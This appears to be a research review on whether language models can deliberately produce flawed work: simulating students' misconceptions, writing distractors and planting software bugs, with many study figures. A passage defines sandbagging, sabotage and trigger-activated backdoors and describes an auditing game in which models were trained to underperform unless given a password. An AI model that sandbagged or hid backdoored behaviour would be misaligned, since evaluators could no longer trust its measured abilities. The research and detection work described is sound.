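# Can language models reliably produce deliberately flawed work on request?

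## What does it take to produce flawed work on request?

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text and then writes its own, such as exam answers or computer code. Developers train these models mostly to be right, but some people need work with a mistake in it and ask a model to put one there. A planted flaw is an error that a model or a person deliberately puts into a piece of work because somebody asked for it.

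A request for flawed work may call for one particular wrong answer, even though most questions have far more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose a teacher types: "Give the range of 2, 2, 4, 17, −10 as a student would who thinks the range is the largest number." The range of a list is its largest number minus its smallest, so the right answer is 17 − (−10) = 27. The student skips the subtraction and gives the misconception answer, 17. A misconception answer is the wrong answer that follows from a particular misunderstanding. *Learning to Make Mistakes* (Ross and Andreas, 2025) uses this list to illustrate a method for training models on student errors.

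A model can fail the teacher in several ways. It can refuse, perhaps because the request looks like one for misinformation. It can give the correct answer, 27. It can answer 12, which is wrong but reflects a different student's mistake, subtracting the last number from the first. Or it can write "17, although the correct range is 27", which reveals the correct answer. *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (Yeltekin and Bauer, 2026) sorts replies to requests of this kind in a similar way, into "followed", "other wrong" and "correct".

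### Five conditions

Turning each failure around gives a condition that the reply has to meet, and longer pieces of work add one more.

1. The model complies with the request.
2. The work is really wrong.
3. It is wrong in the specified way. (A specified flaw is a planted flaw whose kind, place or effect the request laid down.)
4. The stated reader is likely to miss the flaw.
5. The rest of the work is intact.

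The second condition is harder to meet than it sounds. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 rewrite expert solutions to problems in mathematics, science and finance so that each contained an error. They then reviewed and revised the results by hand. Four of the corrupted solutions they kept still reached the right answer by coincidence, despite serious calculation errors. Whether those four count as wrong depends on whether one grades the steps or the final answer.

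Failures of the third condition are sometimes the requester's fault. In the range illustration, the answer 12 appears when the description of the misconception is too loose, saying only that the student "does not find the largest number minus the smallest number". Many wrong answers fit that description, and a model that gives any of them has followed the instruction.

The fourth condition is the hardest to define, because a flaw that fools a schoolchild may not fool an accountant. A request for a "subtle" error therefore needs to specify who will be looking for it, for how long and with what tools. Recchia and colleagues did this for the experts who revised GPT-4's flawed answers to a set of hard science questions. The answers should easily deceive a non-expert with limited training in biology, chemistry or physics, even one who could search the internet for formulas and check sums on a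 calculator. The prompt in *BugPilot* (2025), a method for generating software bugs, defines the reader by tools instead. It asks for a bug that can't be found by reading the code carefully, only by using a debugger, a program that pauses other programs and displays their internal state.

In the range example, the teacher already knows that 17 is wrong, so the reader who matters is someone else, such as a pupil who doesn't yet know what a range is. The fourth condition applies only if the request names such a reader. A model can break it in very crude ways. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) includes a bug-planting prompt that has to forbid comments such as "introduce bug here", which reveal the bug just as "although the correct range is 27" reveals the wrong answer.

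The fifth condition is that the work stays correct outside the requested flaw. A pupil who confuses the range with the largest number may still know that the median of the same list is 2. If a model playing this pupil also gets the median wrong, it has simulated a generally weak student instead of the specific one the teacher asked for. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) includes this condition in its definition of a simulated student, which should acquire a single misconception and still reason correctly on problem types that the misconception does not affect. In software, the same condition rules out a bug that stops the whole program from running.

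### One attempt or many

The single-attempt rate is the share of first tries that meet every condition of the request. It is a product of five probabilities:

single-attempt rate = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

p₁ is the chance that the model complies, p₂ the chance that the work is really wrong given that the model complied, p₃ the chance that it is wrong in the specified way given both of those, and so on. Each factor is conditional on the ones before it, so the formula holds even if the five are not independent. If every factor is 0.9, the product is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the model fails about two requests in five. For the product to reach 0.9, each factor would have to be about 0.98.

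The product also hides the source of the failures. A model that refuses half of all requests and otherwise does them perfectly has a rate of 0.5, and so does a model that never refuses but whose errors the stated reader catches half the time. The two models need different remedies, but they look the same in a study that reports only the product.

Suppose the requester can retry after a failure. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, and a perfect checker picks out any success, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.4 and five tries, this is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 0.92, so a model that fails more often than it succeeds now looks dependable. The corresponding measure in practice is the pipeline yield, the share of source items (problems, programs, documents) for which at least one acceptable flaw remains after repeated tries and filtering.

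Both assumptions behind the 0.92 are shaky, starting with independence. Some items are much harder than others, and a failure on the first try is evidence that the item is one of the hard ones. Suppose the average of 0.4 comes from a collection in which half the items succeed 80% of the time and the other half never do. Five tries then produce a success on almost every item in the first half and none in the second, so the yield is 0.50. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports a similar pattern in ordinary problem-solving, using an older model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on 128 mathematics problems. The model solved the average problem 27% of the time. If the problems had been equally difficult, the chance of at least one correct answer in ten tries would have been 96%. The measured rates for the individual problems gave 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of them. Adding a second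 model helps less than one might hope, since models tend to fail on the same problems. These figures are for right answers, but the same arithmetic applies to planted flaws, and there is little reason to expect success at planting them to be spread more evenly across items.

The checker matters too, because tests, human reviewers and language models acting as judges all let some failures through. Iyengar gives an exact formula for the chance of ending up with a good flaw when the requester keeps one of the accepted candidates at random. In the example above, if the checker accepts every good flaw and one in five bad ones, the chance after five tries is 0.75 instead of 0.92. More tries barely help, because the chance cannot exceed 0.77, the share of accepted candidates that are good. Adding judges does not necessarily fix this. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of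 mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight model judges.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows that the more tries an item needs before a checker accepts it, the more likely the acceptance is to be false. By its formula, if a checker wrongly passes 10% of failures, about 11% of acceptances are false for an item that passes on half its tries, and about 44% are false for an item that passes on one try in five.

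In *WitnessGym*, Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 plant bugs of ten specified types in six real Java projects, with up to three attempts per candidate. They kept a bug only if the model had changed the production code itself, the change looked like the requested type, and an existing test passed on the clean code and exposed the bug in the altered version. The pipeline then disguised the accepted bugs by restructuring the code around them, which could also fail. About 63% of candidates made it through the whole pipeline. That figure doesn't give the success rate for a single attempt. Three independent tries would imply about 28%, but the model saw the test output after a failed attempt, so its later tries were better informed than its first, and the 63% also reflects any failures at the disguising step.

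Yields can also reflect losses that have nothing to do with the model. Recchia and colleagues began with 187 expert solutions and ended with 95 problems (51%). Some of the lost items had mistakes in the original data or explanations too thin to verify, and in others the model had not introduced a reasonable error.

So saying that a model "reliably" produces flawed work has no definite meaning unless we specify which success rate we mean. A model that succeeds on 40% of single attempts could fill a large dataset but would be a poor choice for a live demonstration.

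### Who asks for flawed work

How often a model needs to succeed depends on the requester. People who train models to find or repair errors need many flaws and can discard failed attempts. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, built about 50,000 software-repair tasks this way, in some cases by asking a model to alter a working function so that it misbehaved. Each candidate produced by that method cost 0.38 cents and 56% broke at least one test, so a usable bug cost less than a cent. Costs can be much higher elsewhere. Qi and colleagues put the cost of their 1,300 cases at about $16,500, or nearly $13 each, including failed attempts.

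Evaluators want work whose flaws they already know, so they can test whether a person or a model can find them. They can usually have the model try again, but expert review is expensive. When Recchia and colleagues gave the flawed science answers to specialists, the specialists changed 165 of the model's drafts and accepted 33, or one in six, as they stood. The specialists had been told to make the flaws harder to catch where they could, so a changed draft was not necessarily useless, but the model had clearly left work for them to do.

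Teachers want plausible wrong answers for two main purposes. One is to write distractors, the wrong options in a multiple-choice question that attract people who hold a misconception. For these, a teacher can choose from several suggestions. The other is to simulate a student for trainee teachers to practise on. In a live conversation, the model gets one try at each reply and nothing checks it before the trainee sees it, so the simulated student's usefulness depends on how often a single attempt succeeds.

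In an auditing game, one team plants a hidden fault in a model and another team tries to find it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models. It trained some of them to score below their ability under certain conditions, while the others were harmless but had odd habits meant to mislead. A blue team then had to identify the underperforming models. Each underperforming model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one task when the prompt contained a secret password. This requirement showed that the model still had the ability and that the red team had planted the low score.

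### Planted flaws and their neighbours

A model can give the same wrong answer without being asked for one. If it has a weak grasp of statistics, it might say that the range is 17 because it has made the student's mistake itself. Counting wrong outputs therefore overstates how often a model planted an error. An experiment by Yang and colleagues gives a rough idea of by how much. Besides asking a model for faulty alterations, they gave it only a function's header and description and asked it to write the function afresh, with no mention of bugs. At least one test failed for 35% of these rewrites, compared with 56% of the requested bugs. The comparison is imperfect because the typical rewrite changed 24 lines and the typical requested bug only 3, and in both groups the tests may have missed some real errors. Still, without such a baseline, readers can't tell how much of the 56% resulted from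 the request.

Multiple-choice tests offer a neater way to tell deliberate failure from ignorance. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows it from clinical psychologists, who use it to detect feigned memory loss. Someone who knows nothing scores about as well as guessing would, so someone who scores well below that must be recognising the right answers and avoiding them. On twenty questions with four options each, a guesser gets every one wrong only about three times in a thousand. Being wrong that consistently takes knowledge, which is one reason a weak model may be bad at failing on purpose.

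A model's ability to produce flawed work is also distinct from its willingness. A refusal lowers the single-attempt rate but doesn't show whether the model could have written the flaw. Success on request is poor evidence that a model would do the same thing unasked. *Lessons from a Chimp (2025)* describes the study that coined the term "sandbagging" for language models, in which researchers instructed the model to answer wrongly where a correct answer might give away dangerous information, and it did. This shows that the model can answer wrongly when told to, but not what it would do without the instruction.

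Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, as when a model that can compute ranges wrongly answers 17 to appear weaker on a test. Sabotage means deliberately making work fail or mislead while appearing to do it properly. For example, a school might ask a model for a working gradebook program and receive one that quietly reports the largest mark as the range. A backdoor is a flaw that stays inactive until a chosen trigger appears, so a backdoored gradebook might compute every range correctly until a certain pupil's name came up. Sandbagging describes the level of performance, sabotage describes the pretence, and a backdoor describes when the flaw activates, so the three can overlap. Taylor and colleagues mention models that underperform only when a hidden trigger is present, which is both sandbagging and a backdoor. Any of the three can also be a planted flaw if somebody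 asked for it.

Every single-attempt rate depends on the model and on elicitation, which is the prompting, examples, tools or training that researchers use to bring out a model's abilities. A better-worded request, a worked example or a chance to run the code may raise the rate. A low rate under one short prompt is therefore only a lower bound on the model's ability.

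## Can a model give the wrong answer it was asked for?

Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Are Involuntary Truth-Tellers*, asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, for deliberately wrong solutions to questions from four reasoning benchmarks. These solutions were about as accurate as the model's honest ones. Models have improved a great deal since then, but they do worse when the request leaves more of the work to them. Picking a student's wrong answer from a list is easier than working it out from a description of the student's misunderstanding, and sticking to it when a teacher objects is harder still.

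### Choosing from a list

Yeltekin tested 13 models on 30 misconceptions that beginners have about the programming language Python. Claude Fable 5 wrote two questions for each misconception, one with four options and one true/false. Human reviewers revised four of the 60 questions.

One of the misconceptions is that Python always evaluates both halves of an "and" condition. The program that tests it starts with an empty list, then checks whether the list has any elements and whether its first element is 1. Python stops when the first check fails, and the program prints "safe". A student with the misconception expects Python to run the second check too, look for an element that doesn't exist and crash. Each model received the question, the options and a description of the misconception, and had to answer as that student would.

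| Model | Misconception answer | Correct answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 96.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.0% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 90.0% | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 88.4% | 8.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 86.7% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3:30b | 86.7% | 11.6% | 1.7% |
| OLMo-3:7b | 76.7% | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5:14b | 61.7% | 35.0% | 3.3% |
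| Qwen2.5-coder:14b | 55.0% | 36.7% | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-coder:7b | 53.4% | 33.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-coder:30b | 45.0% | 53.3% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5:7b | 38.3% | 55.0% | 6.7% |

The first six are commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The others are open-weight models, which anyone can download. The number after the colon is the model's size in billions of parameters.

All 13 models failed more often by giving the correct answer than by giving a wrong answer other than the one requested. For most of the models, a lack of Python ability doesn't explain these failures. When asked for correct answers to the same questions, all six commercial models got 60 out of 60 and Qwen3-coder:30b got 58.

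These percentages somewhat overstate the models' ability. The questions listed the answer options, so a model only had to recognise the misconception answer. True/false questions also have just one wrong answer, so any model that avoids the right one gets credit, whatever its reasoning. A model that ignored the misconception and picked a wrong option at random would succeed on all 30 true/false questions and about a third of the four-option ones, or roughly 67% overall. Five of the open-weight models scored below that.

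The commercial models scored well above it. Opus 5 missed only two questions, so it must have chosen the misconception answer on at least 28 of the 30 four-option questions. The evidence for Haiku 4.5 is weaker. It missed nine questions, so its rate on the four-option questions could be as low as 70%.

Yeltekin also concludes that models specialised for coding revert to correct answers because their training contained so much correct code. The table includes three pairs of Qwen models, each with a coding model and an ordinary one, that can be used to check this. At 30 billion parameters the claim holds, with the coding model choosing the misconception answer 45.0% of the time and the ordinary one 86.7%. At 14 billion the gap is only four questions out of 60, and the two models gave the correct answer about equally often. At 7 billion the ordinary model is the one that keeps giving correct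 answers, though the gap of nine questions could be chance. So only the 30-billion pair supports the claim. The reasoning of Qwen3-coder:30b does show it starting out as the student and then switching to solving the problem, but this is evidence about only one coding model.

Choosing a particular wrong answer is harder when all the wrong options are plausible. Ross and Andreas used school mathematics questions from Eedi. Experts had written three wrong options for each question and labelled many of them with the misconception behind them. GPT-4.1 solved 92.4% of the questions but picked the option that matched a stated misconception only 66.3% of the time. The figures were 85.0% and 64.1% for GPT-4o, and 74.1% and 40.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Picking one of the three wrong options at random would give 33%. These models are much older than the best ones in the Python test, so it is unclear how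 much of the difference between the two tests comes from the questions.

### Training on invented mistakes

Ross and Andreas then tried to improve a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without showing it any mistakes made by people. To learn to imitate students, a model needs examples in which a misconception, a piece of flawed reasoning and a wrong answer belong together. Their method, MISTAKE, has the model invent such examples and then checks whether the parts fit. With the range question from the first section (2, 2, 4, 17, −10, correct answer 27), it works like this:

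1. The model sees the question and the correct answer and proposes three wrong answers, such as 2, 12 and 17. Together with 27, they form a multiple-choice question.
2. For each wrong answer, the model infers a misconception that would explain it. For 17, this might be "believes the range is the largest number in the list".
3. The model receives the multiple-choice question and the misconception, but not the wrong answer that prompted it, and reasons its way to an answer as the student.
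4. The method compares this answer with the one it started from.

An example is cycle-consistent if the misconception inferred from a wrong answer leads the simulated student back to that same answer. The answer 17 passes this test, but 2 fails because the model inferred only the loose description discussed in the first section, and the simulated student answered 12.

Ross and Andreas trained one copy of the model to simulate students and another to infer misconceptions. They used the trained copies to generate new examples and repeated the process for four rounds. In the best-performing version, they gave extra weight in training to cycle-consistent examples, which return to their starting point, and dropped any examples in which the simulated student gave the correct answer. Keeping only the cycle-consistent examples worked slightly worse.

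The check works because a misconception unrelated to an answer is unlikely to lead back to it. But the test isn't strict, because the simulated student sees the four options and an irrelevant misconception will sometimes lead back to the answer by luck. The same base model also plays both parts, so a misunderstanding that both copies share can pass. The check also doesn't test whether real students make the mistake.

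For that, Ross and Andreas compared the results with the experts' labels. They measured three things:

- **Simulating a student.** The share of cases in which the model picked the option matching a stated misconception rose from 40.83% to 44.43%.
- **Inferring a misconception.** The model's score rose from 0.178 to 0.204. An answer scores 1 if the true misconception comes first in a ranked list of candidates, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on down to the 25th place.
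- **Writing distractors.** The share of generated wrong answers that matched one of the experts' wrong options rose from 22.56% to 37.14%.

The first gain is small, and it leaves the model closer to the 33% of a random wrong choice than to GPT-4.1's 66.3%. The third is much larger, but it comes largely from discarding answers. The 22.56% covers every wrong answer the model proposed, while the 37.14% covers only those that survived the cycle check. The third gain therefore reflects what a requester can get by filtering more than how the model does on single attempts. The same filter helps stronger models less, raising GPT-4.1 from 44.7% to 49.0%.

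### Constructing the answer

Without a list, the least demanding request is for any wrong answer. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, used such requests to build training data. For mathematics problems, they told the model to get one step wrong, carry the wrong value through the rest of the working and never state the correct answer. They kept only solutions with a wrong final number. For trivia questions, they used another model to screen out refusals and answers that hinted at the mistake. These checks cover the first two conditions from the previous section, that the model complies and that its answer is really wrong, but not whether exactly one step went wrong.

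They also asked the model to rewrite its answers to be "even wronger", which shows how widely the answers to a loose request can vary. Asked where to see the Eiffel Tower, one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave answers ranging from Madrid, which could pass for a real person's mistake, to "floating in the Gulf of Mexico", which could not.

Producing one particular wrong answer is a stricter test. For this test, *MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) turns 101 documented misconceptions in school mathematics into small programs. Each program applies one faulty rule to any suitable problem and computes the answer a student following that rule would give. For example, a student who believes that √(a² + b²) equals a + b would evaluate √(x² + 4) at x = 3 as 3 + 2 = 5. The correct answer is √13, about 3.61.

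Chen and colleagues gave three models a description of a misconception and a new problem, with no answer options. On average, the models produced the misconception answer 47.5% of the time: 39.6% for Llama-3.3-70B, 53.9% for Qwen3-80B-Think and 48.8% for gpt-oss-120b. When asked for correct answers, they solved 68.5% of the problems. That is low for school mathematics, so some of the failures may come from awkward problems or strict marking rather than the misconception.

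In another version of the test, the models saw one wrong answer from a student instead of a description, and had to predict the same student's answer to a differently worded problem. Their average was similar, at 49.3%, but the two stronger models did better with the example, gpt-oss-120b by eight points. Across nine models, seeing the student's working as well as the answer added another 3 to 15 points. Someone who wants a particular mistake may therefore get better results by including an example of it.

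In *Can LLMs Model Incorrect Student Reasoning?*, Zengaffinen, Opedal and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure. They asked DeepSeek-V3.2, a large Chinese open-weight model, to answer 429 Eedi problems as a student making a stated error, again without options. They checked the answers by hand and found that 92% followed from a reasonable reading of the error, but only 62% matched the wrong option the experts had written for it.

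The 30-point gap exists because a description of a misconception can fit several wrong answers. Suppose a student simplifying (6 + 9m)/3 forgets to divide both terms. Dividing only the 6 gives 2 + 9m, and dividing only the 9m gives 6 + 3m. Both answers fit the description, but if the marking scheme lists only one, a model that gives the other is marked as failing.

Chen and colleagues marked responses against a single computed answer, so their 47.5% is more comparable to the 62% than to the 92%. The models also differ, and DeepSeek-V3.2 is the largest of the four. On this evidence, a strong reasoning model can usually carry out an error described to it, but whether it reaches the exact number the requester had in mind depends heavily on the description.

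### Inventing distractors

A teacher who needs distractors usually needs the model to think of the misconceptions as well as apply them. Zengaffinen and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 for three distractors for each of the 429 problems and counted how many of the experts' three distractors the models reproduced. DeepSeek reproduced 34% and GLM 42% when they had to answer immediately, and both reproduced 52% when they could reason first.

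Reasoning also nearly stopped the models from offering correct answers as distractors. DeepSeek-V3.2 included an average of 0.39 correct answers in each set of three without reasoning, and 0.02 with it. The written reasoning suggests why, since in more than nine out of ten cases the model first worked through a full solution. In most of those cases, it then went back to a particular step, put an error there and followed the consequences. In a sample of 15 problems, DeepSeek-V3.2 considered an average of 12.6 possible student solutions before settling on three.

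About half of the experts' distractors are still missing, so Zengaffinen and colleagues looked for the stage at which the process breaks down. They tested four possibilities:

- **Carrying out the error.** This is the 92% result, so it is rarely the problem.
- **Organising the work.** A prompt that laid out every stage, from solving the problem to selecting the final three, raised the match from 52% to 55%, which is within the margin of error.
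- **Finding the correct answer.** Putting it in the prompt raised the match to 56%, which Zengaffinen and colleagues report as a significant improvement.
- **Choosing among the candidates.** In 30 problems with a poor match, the models had considered and then rejected about one plausible wrong answer per problem.

They conclude that the models' weak points are finding the correct answer and selecting the final set of distractors. The evidence that models have trouble finding the correct answer is fairly good, but this explains little of the shortfall, because the models still missed 44% of the experts' distractors when given the correct answer. The evidence that they select poorly is weaker. A model that considers a dozen candidates and can keep only three will always reject some plausible ones, and the experts may not have chosen those either.

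The shortfall is probably due partly to the measure, which counts a good distractor as a miss if the experts didn't happen to write it. Outside mathematics, Alhazmi, Sheng and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fine-Tuning*, gave GPT-3.5-turbo questions with their correct answers and asked for distractors. On five sets of science and general-knowledge questions, the model's first suggestion matched a human-written distractor only 21% to 36% of the time, even with the best prompt for each set. Yet when six academics and doctors rated distractors for 30 questions on a five-point scale, one version of the model's distractors scored higher than the human-written ones for relevance (4.14 against 3.73) and difficulty (3.51 against 3.28). The sample was small and no students took the questions, but the ratings suggest that a low match rate doesn't mean the distractors are bad.

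GPT-3.5-turbo, whose deliberately wrong solutions came out mostly right in 2024, also repeated the correct answer in well under 1% of cases here. Of the several differences between the tasks, two probably matter most. The prompt now contained the correct answer, which showed the model what to avoid, and the model had to write only a short wrong answer instead of a whole wrong argument.

### Following a mistake to its end

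Much newer models still struggle to follow a whole flawed argument to its wrong answer. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026) removed the final answers from flawed solutions to mathematics word problems and asked models to finish them, following the student's logic without correcting it. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the student's wrong answer in 21.6% of cases and the correct answer in 70.4%. The less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached the wrong answer in 40.0% of cases, and gpt-oss-20b, a far smaller model, in about 50%. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised the wrong-answer rate to only 25.7% for Opus, but to about 61% for gpt-oss-20b.

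This looks like the opposite of the Python results, in which Opus 5 did best. The Claude models in the two studies are of different generations, which may account for some of the difference. The tasks also differ. In the Python test, the prompt named the misconception and listed the answer that went with it. Here the model had to work out the student's mistake from a partial solution and then keep making it in the remaining steps. GPT-3.5-turbo had played the students in the collection these solutions came from, so some of the mistakes may not follow any consistent rule, and a model that can't find the rule has little to guide it except the correct method.

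Still, the task is possible. Ikram and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a very small model, on other solutions from the same collection. It then reached the student's answer in 70.2% of cases and the correct answer in only 4.6%.

Ikram and colleagues also describe a failure that a check of the final answer would miss. In one problem, Julia has a package of spoons, receives 5 more, uses 3 and ends up with 12. The package held 10 spoons, but the student answered 4. When asked for reasoning that leads to 4, Claude Sonnet 4 set up the right equation and found 10. It then subtracted 6 to get 4, giving only the inadequate reason that Julia had used 3 of her own spoons. The answer is the one requested, but it doesn't come from a student's misunderstanding. They call this "correct-then-fudge" and use a model as a judge to remove such cases.

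This matters for the earlier figures too, because Yeltekin and Ross and Andreas scored only the option that a model picked. A model could do well on their tests by solving the problem and then looking for the option that fits the description. That is good enough for someone who needs a distractor, but not for someone who wants to show trainee teachers how a confused student thinks.

### Sustaining it when a teacher objects

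A simulated student also has to respond to teaching. Real students with a firm misconception tend to keep it until somebody addresses it, and a trainee teacher needs to practise finding out what it is. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) tested whether models also keep a misconception until it is addressed, using seven models with 4 to 120 billion parameters and problems from MalruleLib and Eedi.

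Each model played a student who had given a particular wrong answer and believed it was correct. It then received one of three kinds of feedback. Targeted feedback addressed the misconception behind the answer. Misaligned feedback addressed a different misconception from the same area of mathematics. Generic feedback was always the same: "That's not the right answer. Can you try again?" Do and colleagues recorded how often the model switched to the correct answer, and combined the three rates into a score:

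selective flip score = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G)

F_T, F_M and F_G are the rates of switching after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. A student who switches only when the feedback addresses the misconception would score 1. One who switches equally often whatever the teacher says would score 0. On the MalruleLib problems, with the basic prompt, the results were:

| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | Score |
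|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94% | 93% | 92% | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-80B-Instruct | 95% | 94% | 93% | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-80B-Thinking | 96% | 95% | 95% | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95% | 94% | 92% | 0.02 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

No model scored above 0.14 on either set of problems with either prompt. The Llama models scored slightly higher than the others, but this does not show much understanding of the misconception. They switched less often after generic feedback, but misaligned feedback worked on them almost as well as targeted feedback.

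In one failure, the student had answered 13 to the equation |x + 1| = −14, which has no solution because an absolute value can't be negative. The misaligned feedback warned against splitting the expression inside the bars, which was not the student's mistake. Qwen3-80B-Thinking, playing the student, replied that it had forgotten that absolute values are never negative, although the teacher had not mentioned this. The model had solved the problem itself and presented the result as a response to the feedback.

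A serious objection to this test is that the models were not told to keep the mistake until the right feedback came. Do and colleagues gave them the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, and asked them to respond "as a real student would". A real student who hears "try again" might well correct the answer, and the study has no human students for comparison. The results therefore show what models do by default, and a more explicit request might produce better results.

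In a further experiment, Do and colleagues addressed part of the objection by having the models explain the wrong answer in one sentence before any feedback arrived, which gave each model a line of reasoning to defend. Several of the stronger models gave coherent explanations that fitted the misconception, then abandoned them just as readily. So a model can describe a misconception well without keeping to it in later responses.

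Do and colleagues raised the scores of the two smallest models by fine-tuning them on examples of students who changed their answers after targeted feedback but not after other feedback. Qwen3-4B's score rose by 0.555 on the MalruleLib problems and 0.250 on the Eedi ones, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose by 0.447 and 0.090. The gains may be smaller on Eedi because its distinctions between misconceptions are finer, which makes targeted and misaligned feedback harder to tell apart.

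Training a model on a misconception can make it get other problems wrong. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* reports that models trained on a single algebra misconception applied it to problems where it didn't belong, unless the training also included correctly solved problems. Final answers alone did not teach the misconception, no matter how many were used. The training examples had to include the step where the reasoning went wrong.

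### When better solvers make worse students

Three of these studies use the Eedi questions, which allows a rough comparison. GPT-4.1 chose a specified wrong answer from a list 66% of the time. Asked to construct a wrong answer, DeepSeek-V3.2 matched the experts 62% of the time and gave a defensible answer 92% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B, asked to sustain a wrong answer, switched to the correct one in 97% of cases after being told only that it was wrong. The studies used different models and prompts, so small differences between these figures aren't meaningful. Still, it seems that a strong model can produce a wrong answer nearly as well without a list of options, but rarely keeps to it after a teacher objects.

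Models that are better at math also seem better at choosing a requested wrong answer but worse at sustaining a flawed solution. Among the GPT models that Ross and Andreas tested, those that solved more problems were also better at picking the misconception answer. In the results from Do and colleagues, the models that could most easily find the correct answer unaided were the least selective about when to switch to it. Opus 4.6 did poorly at finishing flawed solutions, which fits the same pattern. This is probably because a good solver can always find the correct answer easily. A later section discusses why models are drawn to it.

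This is good news for teachers who want distractors, since newer models should keep improving and a person can discard the bad suggestions. The outlook for simulated students is worse. When an untrained GPT-OSS-120B plays the student, it corrects its mistake 94% of the time even if the trainee misdiagnoses the mistake and explains the wrong thing, compared with 96% after a correct diagnosis. The trainee gets almost the same reward either way, and so learns very little about diagnosing mistakes.

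## Can a model plant software bugs that work?

A model can usually plant a working bug if it gets a few tries. In three studies that allow an estimate, between 44% and 56% of single attempts produced a bug that made a test fail, and two pipelines with retries reached about 94%. None of these figures comes from one of today's strongest models. Working bugs are easy to count because a computer can run the flawed program and record whether it misbehaves. But a failing test doesn't show that the bug is hard to find or that a programmer might have made it, and sometimes a test fails when there is no bug.

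### What a failing test proves

Take the gradebook program from the first section, and suppose that a model plants the bug by deleting the subtraction, so that the program reports the largest mark as the range. The usual check has three steps:

1. Run the program's existing tests on the original code and note which ones pass.
2. Apply the model's change and make sure that the program still runs.
3. Run the tests again, and keep the change only if at least one test that used to pass now fails.

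A test that feeds in 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10 and expects a range of 27 will now fail, because the program returns the largest mark, 17. But a test that uses the marks 0, 5 and 9 will still pass, because the range and the largest mark are both 9. If that is the only test of the range, the check discards a bug that works.

Hardware engineers also write their designs as code and test them in simulation, so the same check works there. In *BugGen*, Jasper, Luu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, plant bugs in five designs from the open-source chip project OpenTitan. The model made 1,000 small edits of eight kinds, such as replacing an "and" with an "or". Of the edits, 538 made a test fail, 358 stopped the design from compiling, and 104 compiled and passed every test. The tests therefore missed 16% of the edits that compiled. They missed 72 of 153 for one design, a cipher controller,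 and none for two others. Some of the 104 edits may not change the design's behaviour. An engineer would have to spend time telling these apart from real bugs, and the automatic check is meant to save that time.

A test can also fail when nothing is clearly wrong. *BugPilot* describes a case from Faker, a library that generates made-up names, addresses and other data. A model added a new category, "technology", which caused a test that compared the categories with a fixed list to fail. Arguably the list just needed updating. In another case, a test in Pygments, which colours program code for display, failed with a message congratulating the programmer on improving a colour contrast. In both cases the model was adding a feature and nobody had asked for a bug, but the changes still counted as bugs under the check. *BugPilot* does not report how common such cases are.

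The check covers the second of the five conditions in the first section (the work is really wrong) and part of the fifth (the rest of the work is intact). Confirming that the bug is of the requested kind requires a separate check. For this, Qi and colleagues checked only the form of the edit.

Testing the fourth condition, that a stated reader is likely to miss the flaw, requires an actual reader. Researchers usually give another model the broken program and a description of the symptoms, then measure the resolve rate, which is how often the model produces a repair that makes the tests pass. A low resolve rate suggests that the bugs are hard. But the description reveals that there is a bug, and the model can run the code, so a colleague skimming the change before approving it might still miss a bug with a high resolve rate.

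### One try or several

Each bug in the OpenTitan experiment consisted of two edits. The model's first attempt worked 56.4% of the time, and allowing up to two retries raised the success rate to 94.2%. That is slightly better than the 91.7% expected from three independent tries. Retries on the same item would be expected to do worse than independent tries, because a failure usually means the item is hard, as the first section discussed. But here the model could move to another part of the design and try another kind of edit, with a record of what had failed before.

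The model had an instruction to avoid parts of the design where earlier bugs had gone undetected. This steers new bugs towards the best-tested code and raises the yield, but it would not help an engineer who wanted to find gaps in the tests. Jasper and colleagues therefore let users switch the instruction off.

Jasper and colleagues also compared their system with Certitude, a commercial tool that applies preset edits, on a smaller design. Certitude's edits made a test fail 73% of the time (167 of 230), and the language model's did so 67% of the time (133 of 198). The language model's edits compiled more often (85% against 73%), but 36 of them went undetected, compared with 2 of Certitude's. Simple rules were just as good at making tests fail, so at least here, the case for using a language model depends on the kind of bugs it produces.

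### Four ways to get a bug

Someone who needs many bugs doesn't have to ask for them. There are four main methods:

1. Ask for a bug. The model sees working code and breaks it on purpose.
2. Ask for a rewrite. The model writes a function afresh from its description, and the pipeline keeps the versions that fail a test.
3. Ask for a new feature. The instructions forbid breaking anything, and the pipeline keeps the runs in which the model breaks something anyway.
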